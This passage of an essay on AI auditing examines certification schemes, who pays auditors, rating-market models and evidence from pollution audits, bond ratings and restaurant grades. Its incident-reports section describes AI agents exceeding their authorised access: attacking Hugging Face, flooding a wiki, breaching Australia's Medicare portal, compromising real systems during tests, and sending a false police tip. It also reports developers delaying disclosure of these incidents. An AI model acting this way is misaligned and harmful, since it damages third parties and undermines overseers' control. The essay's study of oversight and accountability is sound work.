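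Frequent retesting is an advantage for products that change quickly. But Zeltser points out that the seller decides which of its agents to submit and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them an incentive to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent failed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much AIUC would pay in claims compared with what it earns from certifying more companies. The incentive also applies only to losses the insurance covers.

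Customers most need to know how often careless companies pass certification. Suppose half of all applicants are careful, and 90% of the careful ones pass. If 60% of the careless ones also pass, a certificate raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to only 60%. If just 10% of the careless ones pass, the chance rises to 90%.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents and holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way towards certification, and that one customer finished in four weeks. Customers may pass quickly because they inherit good safeguards from the platform or because the tests are easy, so speed alone doesn't show how reliable the certificate is.

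In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver alleged that a compliance start-up of that name invented evidence for its customers and drafted the conclusions that auditors then signed. The company's chief executive called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance. The dispute concerns older, general security standards, not ISO 42001 or AIUC-1, but AI certificates could be faked in the way alleged if companies choose their auditors and customers see only the final verdict.

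### Release delays and training pauses

Some of the most visible delays of 2026 were involuntary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government had asked for time to assess the model. The government had already made Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These delays show that officials were worried about the models' abilities, but they are little evidence of what the developers would have done on their own.

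OpenAI's training pauses are better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI presumably lost valuable time in a competitive market by stopping work on its best models.

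But even a careless company might stop training after losing control of a model, if only to avoid another scandal. Outsiders also could not see how much work stopped or what OpenAI lost. The changes it made are more informative, because an auditor could test them. OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

### Incident reports

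A developer is most believable when it reports a failure that nobody else was likely to discover. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack does not fully meet that standard. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19. OpenAI found evidence the next day that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

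OpenAI later admitted in a 37-page report that earlier warning signs could have led to a faster response. The company deserves some credit for naming itself as the source of the attack and inviting outside investigators. But the victim had already made the attack public, and the report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

OpenAI did not disclose another incident before researchers made it public. From mid-May, its agents had been writing on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it chose not to disclose the incident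 because it was similar to others it had already shared. It then promised to publish rules for reporting such incidents.

Fortune (2026) adds that after the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer. No American law required it to disclose them. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki incident but would not say when. Such a report may help a regulator but not customers who never see it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately, while their public reporting remains uneven.

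OpenAI became more open afterwards. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Some of those affected still waited months for a warning. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

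Anthropic's record supports the case for voluntary disclosure somewhat better. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the four models involved by searching 481 million transcripts in its own records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of the four had attacked a real company's website in four test runs.

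Anthropic also published evidence that weakened its own excuse, which was that the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. Anthropic released that transcript so that outsiders could study it. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to leave this out. However, Anthropic chose which transcript to release, and the judgement that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use is also Anthropic's.

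A developer that wants to be open can still report only the problems it notices. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic reported this among other unintended actions in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay, as with OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face attack, looks more like weak monitoring than concealment. Outside auditors could check that the monitoring works and that the developer reports what it finds.

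### Do buyers reward safety?

Developers will pay for good safety signals only if somebody rewards them for it. Some evidence suggests that business customers do. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than the public does. But Amazon, which the index also classes as business-focused, scored in the middle, and the companies differ in many other ways.

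Purchasing rules provide a more direct incentive. Inc. reports that standard security certificates can decide whether a supplier wins a contract with a large company or a government. If buyers treated AI certificates the same way, a developer could recover the cost of an audit from a single large sale. AI certificates are much less common, and ISMS.online says fewer than 500 organisations worldwide held ISO 42001 certificates in early 2026. Zeltser says a company's clearest reason to seek AIUC-1 certification would be that its customers ask for it, but does not report how many customers do.

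Insurers may also reward safety. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs says its AIUC-1 certificate allowed leading insurers to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time. An insurer that expects to pay for failures has a strong reason to care whether a certificate reflects real safety. But this is one company's account of its own certificate, and it does not show whether certified companies pay lower premiums or have fewer accidents.

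None of this shows how much more a buyer would pay for a certified system than for the same system without a certificate. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues could not measure this because its prices were fixed. A useful test would offer hospitals the same sepsis system at different prices, with and without an independent audit, and record which offers they accepted. It would also need to compare audits of different quality, because if hospitals paid as much for a system that passed an easy audit as for one that passed a demanding audit, developers would have little reason to buy the demanding one.

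## How the payer shapes what an auditor reports

Even a hospital that demands a thorough audit may have to rely on an auditor that someone else hired. Suppose the developer of a sepsis system sets aside $400,000 for an audit. It talks to three firms and picks the one with the mildest past reports. It agrees with the firm on a scope that covers adults but not children, and decides which records the auditor may see. The auditor could study 50 missed diagnoses or 500 for the same fee, and nobody outside would know. When the draft arrives, the developer asks the auditor to change "serious weakness" to "area for improvement". If the report is still unfavorable, the contract may let the developer keep it private.

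Payment can affect the choice of auditor, the audit's scope, the auditor's access and effort, the wording of the report and the decision to publish it. Wanting next year's contract can be enough to influence an auditor, even without a bribe. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely sees the terms, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

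Economists have modelled several of these problems, often with credit ratings in mind. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for it. These economists reach different conclusions about who should pay, mainly because they make different assumptions about what can go wrong.

### A certificate that tells buyers almost nothing

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyzes what a certifier with no competitors would choose to reveal. In the markets it studies, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

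Suppose one auditor can examine, at no cost to itself, all five developers from the disclosure example, whose systems are worth $200,000, $160,000, $120,000, $80,000 and $40,000 to a hospital. It charges every developer the same fee. If it publishes each system's exact value, it can earn at most $180,000, by charging $60,000 and selling audits to the three developers with the most valuable systems.

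Now suppose the auditor gives every applicant the same certificate. Hospitals will pay $120,000 for a certified system, which is the average value, and will assume that a developer without a certificate has the worst system, worth $40,000. Each of the five developers will therefore pay up to $80,000 for a certificate. The auditor earns $400,000, and hospitals learn nothing about which systems are better. If a sixth system did more harm than good, the auditor would gain by rejecting it, but would still give the other five the same certificate.

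This result holds only if the certifier has a monopoly and charges a flat fee. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, and Pollrich and Strausz (2023) explain the role of the flat fee in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*. In the example, the auditor could publish exact values and still earn $400,000 by charging $160,000 for the best verdict, $120,000, $80,000 and $40,000 for the next three, and nothing for the worst.

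An auditor who earns more for a better verdict may exaggerate, and regulators favoured flat fees for this reason after the 2008 financial crisis. Pollrich and Strausz's result suggests that a rule on audit fees should come with a rule on what the report must contain, because a profit-seeking auditor may otherwise respond to a flat fee by issuing a vaguer certificate. Their model leaves out dishonesty, so it does not show that the regulators were wrong.

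In these models, the auditor can also observe quality directly. Corrao instead studies certifiers that rely on what the rated party tells them, as American nursing-home ratings largely do. The best policy in that case is much more detailed than pass or fail, and the rated party keeps some of the gain. Basic AI audits, in which the auditor mostly accepts the developer's statements, are closer to Corrao's case than to Lizzeri's.

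### Sellers signal and buyers inspect

In Lizzeri's model, trade is already efficient without a certifier, so certificates only move money between the parties. An auditor has more reason to be informative if good systems would not sell without an audit. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) studies such a market and compares what happens when the seller or the buyer commissions certification, assuming the certifier is honest and always right. The paper's formulas give the following results for an invented market.

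Four in ten developers have a safe system, which costs $110,000 to supply and is worth $200,000 to a hospital. The rest have a careless system, which costs nothing and is worth $40,000. The average system is worth $104,000, so without audits safe developers cannot cover their costs. The auditor spends $20,000 on each audit and sets whatever fee earns it the most.

| | Developer pays | Hospital pays |
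|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of systems that get an audit | 40% | 53% |
| Hospitals that pay $120,000 for a careless system | None | 13% |
| Average total gain per hospital, after the cost of audits | $52,000 | $38,700 |

When developers pay for audits, only the safe ones buy them. Hospitals therefore know that a developer without an audit is careless, and they offer $40,000 for its system.

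When hospitals pay for audits, they can't infer anything about a developer from the lack of one. Safe developers ask for $120,000, and two-thirds of careless developers copy that price. If no careless developers copied it, hospitals would stop auditing, and copying would become profitable again. Hospitals end up auditing two-thirds of the systems offered at $120,000 and buying the rest without an audit.

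The auditor also profits when hospitals are unsure about a system, because they will then pay more to inspect it. In the example, the auditor's most profitable fee leaves a hospital with a 50% chance that a $120,000 system is careless.

A public subsidy that cuts the hospital's fee below about $12,200 reverses the ranking, so that hospital-commissioned audits create more total value than developer-paid ones. With a fee close to zero, hospitals need to check only 80% of high-priced systems to keep careless developers honest, and the total gain rises to about $53,600. That is only $1,600 more than when developers pay, and the subsidy costs $6,400 per hospital. The advantage disappears if each dollar of tax raised costs the economy more than 25 cents on top of the dollar itself.

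Stahl and Strausz give consumer testing organisations as real examples of this arrangement. Germany's Stiftung Warentest earned €39.5 million from sales in 2012 and received a €3.5 million government subsidy.

### When nobody sees how hard the auditor works

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, drop the assumption that the certifier is always right. In their model, a firm wants investors to fund a project, but nobody, including the firm, knows whether the project is good. A rating agency can find out more by putting in more effort, but effort is costly and nobody else can observe it. If the agency makes no effort, its rating is no more accurate than a coin toss.

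The model compares three customers for the rating: the firm, the investors, and a hypothetical planner who maximizes the total gain for everyone in the market. The table applies the paper's formulas to the values used in its chart. These values assume that a good project succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%, success returns 1.8 times the investment, and half of all projects are good.

| Who orders the rating | Chance that the rating is wrong |
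|---|---|
| The firm | 28% |
| Investors | 24% |
| The planner | 21% |
| Anyone, if effort were visible | 5% |

The firm gets the least accurate rating because, in this example, investors would fund the average project without one. The firm will therefore pay only for what a rating adds, and the agency makes little effort when the fee is low. The firm's option of going unrated also limits what investors can charge it, and so what they can pay the agency, but this limit is looser. The planner, however, can let the agency keep all the gain from the project as a reward for accuracy.

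If investors would not fund an unrated project, the firm cannot go without a rating, and all three customers get equally accurate ratings. An AI developer can go without an audit if its customers buy unchecked systems, as many hospitals do, so it has less reason to pay for an accurate one.

Ratings are better when investors pay for them than when the firm does, but investors also order too many. They pay for a rating even when a project is very likely to be good and the rating is not worth its cost. The total gain can therefore be higher when the firm pays.

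The agency in the model makes an effort only because its pay depends on results. For a promising project, it earns a fee only if it gives a high rating and the project then succeeds. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh treat this as shorthand for reputation, since an agency that predicts well can charge more later. With a flat fee and no later consequences, the agency would take the fee and make no effort.

Two extensions of the model are relevant to AI. In the first, ratings are less accurate for new products, which are harder to assess. In the second, the agency is slow to correct a mistake, because a large reward for correcting its first rating would weaken its incentive to get that rating right. An auditor who passed last year's version of an AI model may be similarly slow to find fault with it, which is one argument for sometimes bringing in a new auditor.

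### Honest auditors or hidden effort

These two models favour different payers because they address different problems. Stahl and Strausz assume that the audit is reliable and study how to get a seller to reveal what it knows. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, the seller knows no more than anyone else, and the problem is how to make the audit reliable.

Stahl and Strausz defend their assumption that testers are honest with the example of car parts. Failures of a part show up later, so a tester who cheats will probably get caught and may have to pay for the damage. Some AI audits are similar. If an auditor reports a sepsis model's accuracy on a fixed set of patient records, another team can repeat the test, and hospitals will soon notice a large error.

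It is much harder to check an auditor's conclusion that a model cannot help criminals attack a power grid, or that thieves could not steal the model, because an auditor can find nothing after either a weak search or a thorough one. Developers are often unsure about such dangers too. Hidden effort therefore better describes audits for rare and severe risks, while the honest-certifier model suits narrow tests that others can repeat.

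Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model does not fit AI audits exactly. Developers usually know something about their weak points, and Kashyap and Kovrijnykh acknowledge that their analysis becomes much harder if the firm has private knowledge. The agency in their model also earns its reward when events prove it right. If a type of AI failure is so rare that events seldom test the auditor's verdict, reputation will motivate the auditor less than it does in the model, whoever pays.

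In the example above, changing who pays the auditor lowers the error rate from 28% to 21% at best, while making the auditor's effort visible lowers it to 5%. Inspecting auditors' work may therefore matter more than who pays them.

The two models could be combined. A developer could decide whether to apply for an audit and pay for it, so that not having one would still count against the developer. Another body could choose the auditor and check the auditor's work.

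### Shopping for a good verdict

A developer can also hire several auditors and publish only the result it likes. Suppose an auditor passes 90% of careful developers and wrongly passes 20% of careless ones, and half of all developers are careful. If each developer hires one auditor, a pass means an 82% chance that the developer is careful. But a careless developer that tries two auditors has a 36% chance of at least one pass, if their errors are independent. If every developer may try two auditors and hide any failures, a published pass means only a 73% chance that the developer is careful, and with three auditors the chance falls to 67%.

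A hospital that knows about the hidden attempts can allow for them, but one that takes the certificate at face value will still believe the 82% figure. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, build their model around this difference between sophisticated and trusting investors. In the model, a company seeking investment sees each proposed rating before it decides whether to buy and publish it. The agency earns nothing from a bad rating, because no company would buy one.

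The agency therefore has its own reason to cheat. It gives a good rating to a bad investment when:

fee > chance that the investment fails × value of the agency's future business

Suppose an auditor would earn $400,000 for passing a carelessly built system but would lose $5 million in future profit if the system failed and exposed the auditor. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is $250,000, so the auditor gains by passing the system. At 10%, the expected loss is $500,000, which is more than the auditor would earn. Bolton and colleagues conclude that inflated ratings are more likely in a boom, when failures are rare and more investors are trusting.

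They also find that two honest agencies can be worse for the market than one. The second agency could provide more information, but it also gives the company another chance to get a good rating that it can show to trusting investors. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. When firms choose between agencies, competition lowers fees, and the agencies put in less effort as a result.

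Lizzeri's more hopeful result about competition is consistent with this, because the certifier in his model gains from being vague, and a competitor can offer a more informative certificate. In the other two models, competition does harm because sellers can hide bad ratings or pay for less effort. More AI auditors would help most if developers could not hide bad ratings or pay for less effort.

Bolton and colleagues recommend three measures together: payment before the agency gives its rating, compulsory publication of every rating, and oversight of the agency's methods. Upfront payment removes the agency's reward for a good rating, but the company could still arrange to hide a bad one unless publication is compulsory. Oversight is necessary because an agency that has already been paid may do as little work as possible, and companies that expected this would not hire it at all.

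They also show that a rule requiring companies to buy ratings from both agencies would prevent shopping. For AI audits, a cheaper alternative might be a public register in which developers record each audit before it starts, so that hospitals could see which audits never produced a report. Developers could still sound out auditors informally before there is anything to register. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

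### Buyers who wait for someone else to pay

Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by hiring the auditor themselves, but each would prefer to read a report that another hospital had bought. Suppose a report costs $20,000 and is worth $50,000 to each hospital. Any hospital would gain from buying it alone, but would gain more by waiting if another hospital was likely to buy it.

If the hospitals cannot coordinate, waiting is worth as much to each as buying when there is a 60% chance that another hospital will pay, since 60% of $50,000 is $30,000. The report then becomes less likely to exist as the number of hospitals that would benefit from it grows. With two hospitals, each buys with a probability of 60%, and there is a 16% chance that neither does. With a hundred, each buys with a probability of less than 1%, and the chance that none does rises to about 40%.

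Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show that free-riding can eliminate ratings when investors pay. They note that credit rating agencies commonly charged investors until the mid-1970s, and that photocopiers then made it harder to keep ratings from people who had not paid. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find that having investors pay is efficient if they can overcome free-riding, but that the market otherwise produces too little information.

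A subscription service could restrict reports to hospitals that pay, but this wastes much of an audit's value and keeps the findings from patients and researchers. Funding from the developer, an industry levy or the state allows everyone to read the report, an advantage even if the auditor does the same work.

### What changes when the public pays

A public body that commissioned the sepsis audit could choose the auditor and include children in the scope. It could also publish every audit report, which would stop developers from hiding failing results. The auditor would not need to please the developer to win its next contract.

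A developer would still want a good verdict if public money paid for the audit. Stahl and Strausz point out that a low-quality seller has a reason to bribe the certifier no matter who hires the certifier. The bribe could also be a well-paid job a year later. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. Publicly funded auditors would need the same rules.

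Public funding does not guarantee effort either. The planner in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model gets better ratings by rewarding accuracy generously. A fixed annual government grant to an institute instead resembles the flat fee that gives the rating agency no reason to work, unless poor audits put jobs or future grants at risk. Professional pride may help, but the model leaves it out for private auditors too.

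Political pressure can replace commercial pressure. A minister may prefer a mild report to help a national AI company succeed, or a harsh one during a dispute with a developer. The government may also be a customer of the company being audited. Outsiders are unlikely to notice such influence if the results stay secret, as they have recently at the American government's AI testing centre. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed.

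A government can also set the wrong scope by law. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, says that New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

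Finally, public funding does not by itself give an auditor access to a developer's models and records. Stiftung Warentest used to order test products directly from manufacturers, but it found that they were tampering with the samples, so it now buys products in shops. Similarly, a public auditor can test an AI model on general sale through an ordinary customer account. For unreleased models and training records, it would depend on the developer's goodwill, as METR did at OpenAI, unless the law gave it access.

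Public money could instead pay for checks on private auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Suppose an auditor can save $100,000 by skipping half the work, and would lose $2 million in future profits without its accreditation. If inspectors repeat one audit in ten and always notice missing work, skipping it costs the auditor $200,000 on average, more than it saves. If they notice only four times in ten, the expected loss falls to $80,000, less than the auditor saves. The inspectors therefore need enough skill and access to redo an audit properly, but they only have to redo one in ten.

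## Evidence from other industries on who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat tested a new way of choosing and paying auditors, and had part of their work repeated to keep them honest. The trial is unusually strong evidence because researchers randomly assigned factories to the new rules. Studies of bond ratings, website seals, restaurant inspections and military suppliers are weaker evidence, but they cover problems that did not arise in Gujarat.

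### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and reports to the state regulator.

Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report, but hardly anyone checked their work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) at a typical textile factory. At the lower price, auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

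Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system, while the rest got a four-part reform.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory pays a negotiated price, about $480 on average | A central pool pays a fixed fee of about $900 |
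| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, about $700 for the least accurate auditors and $1,050 for the most accurate |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories that were still under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

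Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting probably continued, since 39% of the reformed auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

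### Honest reports and cleaner factories

In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

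The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

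Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the estimate relies on strong assumptions about the damage pollution causes and leaves out some of the cost of reducing it. The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extreme readings, which the researchers give reasons to think were genuine. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

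About three in ten factories in each group submitted no audit, even though the regulator could close them for it. The reform did not clearly change this rate. The results also cover only two years, and the colleges that repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much it mattered who paid the auditors, because the factories got all four changes together. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test each change separately.

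Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Among factories under the old system, auditors also appear to have become more accurate after the colleges checked another of their clients, though this evidence is tentative. Both findings suggest that checks and rewards mattered, but neither comes from random assignment.

The parts may also depend on each other. An auditor can take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checks. Checks are less effective if factories can still hire auditors known to be lenient. A randomly assigned auditor will still skimp on the measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

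The central pool held money raised for the study, but taxes or an industry levy could fund a similar pool. The experiment supports a package of reforms in which the audited company neither chooses the auditor nor pays it directly, but it gives no reason to prefer a public subsidy to a levy. Gujarat's old system already had accreditation and rotation, which is a reason to be wary of relying on them for AI auditors.

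### When S&P began charging borrowers

Evidence from bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In 1974 the rating agency S&P switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie's (2011) summary of their research.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the bonds were likely to bring in higher fees or because their credit quality was lower.

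Comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds helps rule out other explanations, such as an improving economy, which should have affected both. But the comparison covers only one company's switch. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before 1974. To find out, researchers need to know which borrowers later failed to repay.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds.

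Duflo and colleagues also cite a study in which Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex securities was more accurate than the team that worked more closely with the business side. An auditor may therefore be able to reduce bias by separating the staff who win contracts from those who reach conclusions.

Investors can want inflated ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Financial rules often let investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn more from a risky bond without holding the extra capital. Hospitals might behave the same way if the law barred them from using uncertified AI. A hospital that wanted a cheap system would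 then prefer an auditor who certified it easily.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers are stronger and less biased signals than the alternatives. It points out that even in the markets at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ones. This shows that the ratings contained useful information, but they could still have been inflated, because raising every rating by one grade would not change the order.

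Ratings can influence buyers even when the rater lacks deep access and the ratings have no legal force. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) studies the first corporate bond ratings, which John Moody published in a book in 1909. Moody graded most listed railroad bonds, and public information largely explained his grades. Yet when a grade was worse than the bond's market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return. A simple, independent rating of AI systems might also help buyers, even if it used only public tests and documents.

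### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

When sellers pay for certification, they also decide whether to apply. TRUSTe sold websites a seal that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

In a web post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type. The judgements of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a website safety service, and Edelman was on its advisory board.

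TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first.

Those facts are consistent with Edelman's result. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, they and the 5.4% of certified sites that were untrustworthy would together make up about 17% of all applicants. TRUSTe would then have rejected about seven in ten of the untrustworthy applicants, but its certified sites would still have been more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without a seal.

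The more likely explanation is that dishonest sites had more to gain from reassuring visitors and could meet TRUSTe's requirements, not that the seal made websites worse. In the model by Candelas and colleagues, good sellers gain more from paying for an inspection because the buyer then discovers their quality. But many website visitors see only the seal, so a bad site that obtains one can benefit at least as much as a good site.

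Not every seal that sellers buy attracts bad sellers. In an earlier version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements. The risk for AI is greatest if a certificate is easy to get and customers rely on it instead of doing their own checks.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Public inspectors had been checking restaurants in Los Angeles for years before the county required restaurants to display the results. In January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to post in their windows. Public inspectors still did the inspections, so the change is evidence about publication more than about funding.

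In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) analysed inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the grades raised hygiene scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the grades were introduced, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

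The hospital result was especially important because scores could have risen without any improvement in hygiene if inspectors had become more lenient once a bad grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. The fall in illness suggested that kitchens had become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found another explanation for the fall in illness. A large salmonella outbreak, linked mainly to eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. Illness was already falling when grading began, and it fell just as much in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

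| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and corrected a restrictive assumption in the original model, the Los Angeles effect disappeared.

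In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall elsewhere in Southern California. They still found a pronounced fall compared with the rest of the state, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) consider it unlikely that the city's grading rule caused the regional decline in illness. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, the decline began in 1994, and a local rule would have taken time to affect restaurants in other counties. Their explanation fits the timing better.

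The grades may still have affected health. Ho and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so even a well-designed study could miss a substantial improvement. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. If those findings are right, customers responded to the grades, but it is uncertain how much cleaner the kitchens became.

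Public inspectors can also be unreliable. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found problems with the design and practice of grading. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable, and grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. The city had allocated $3.2 million, about 19% of its food safety budget, to introduce grading.

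Voluntary publication has had mixed results. In Los Angeles, grades affected restaurants' hygiene scores almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory, though many owners may have expected display to become compulsory everywhere. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, chose to post their grade online after only 58% of inspections. Under the simplest theory of disclosure, nearly every restaurant would have posted its grade, because the county had already done the inspection.

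### Security checks on American military suppliers

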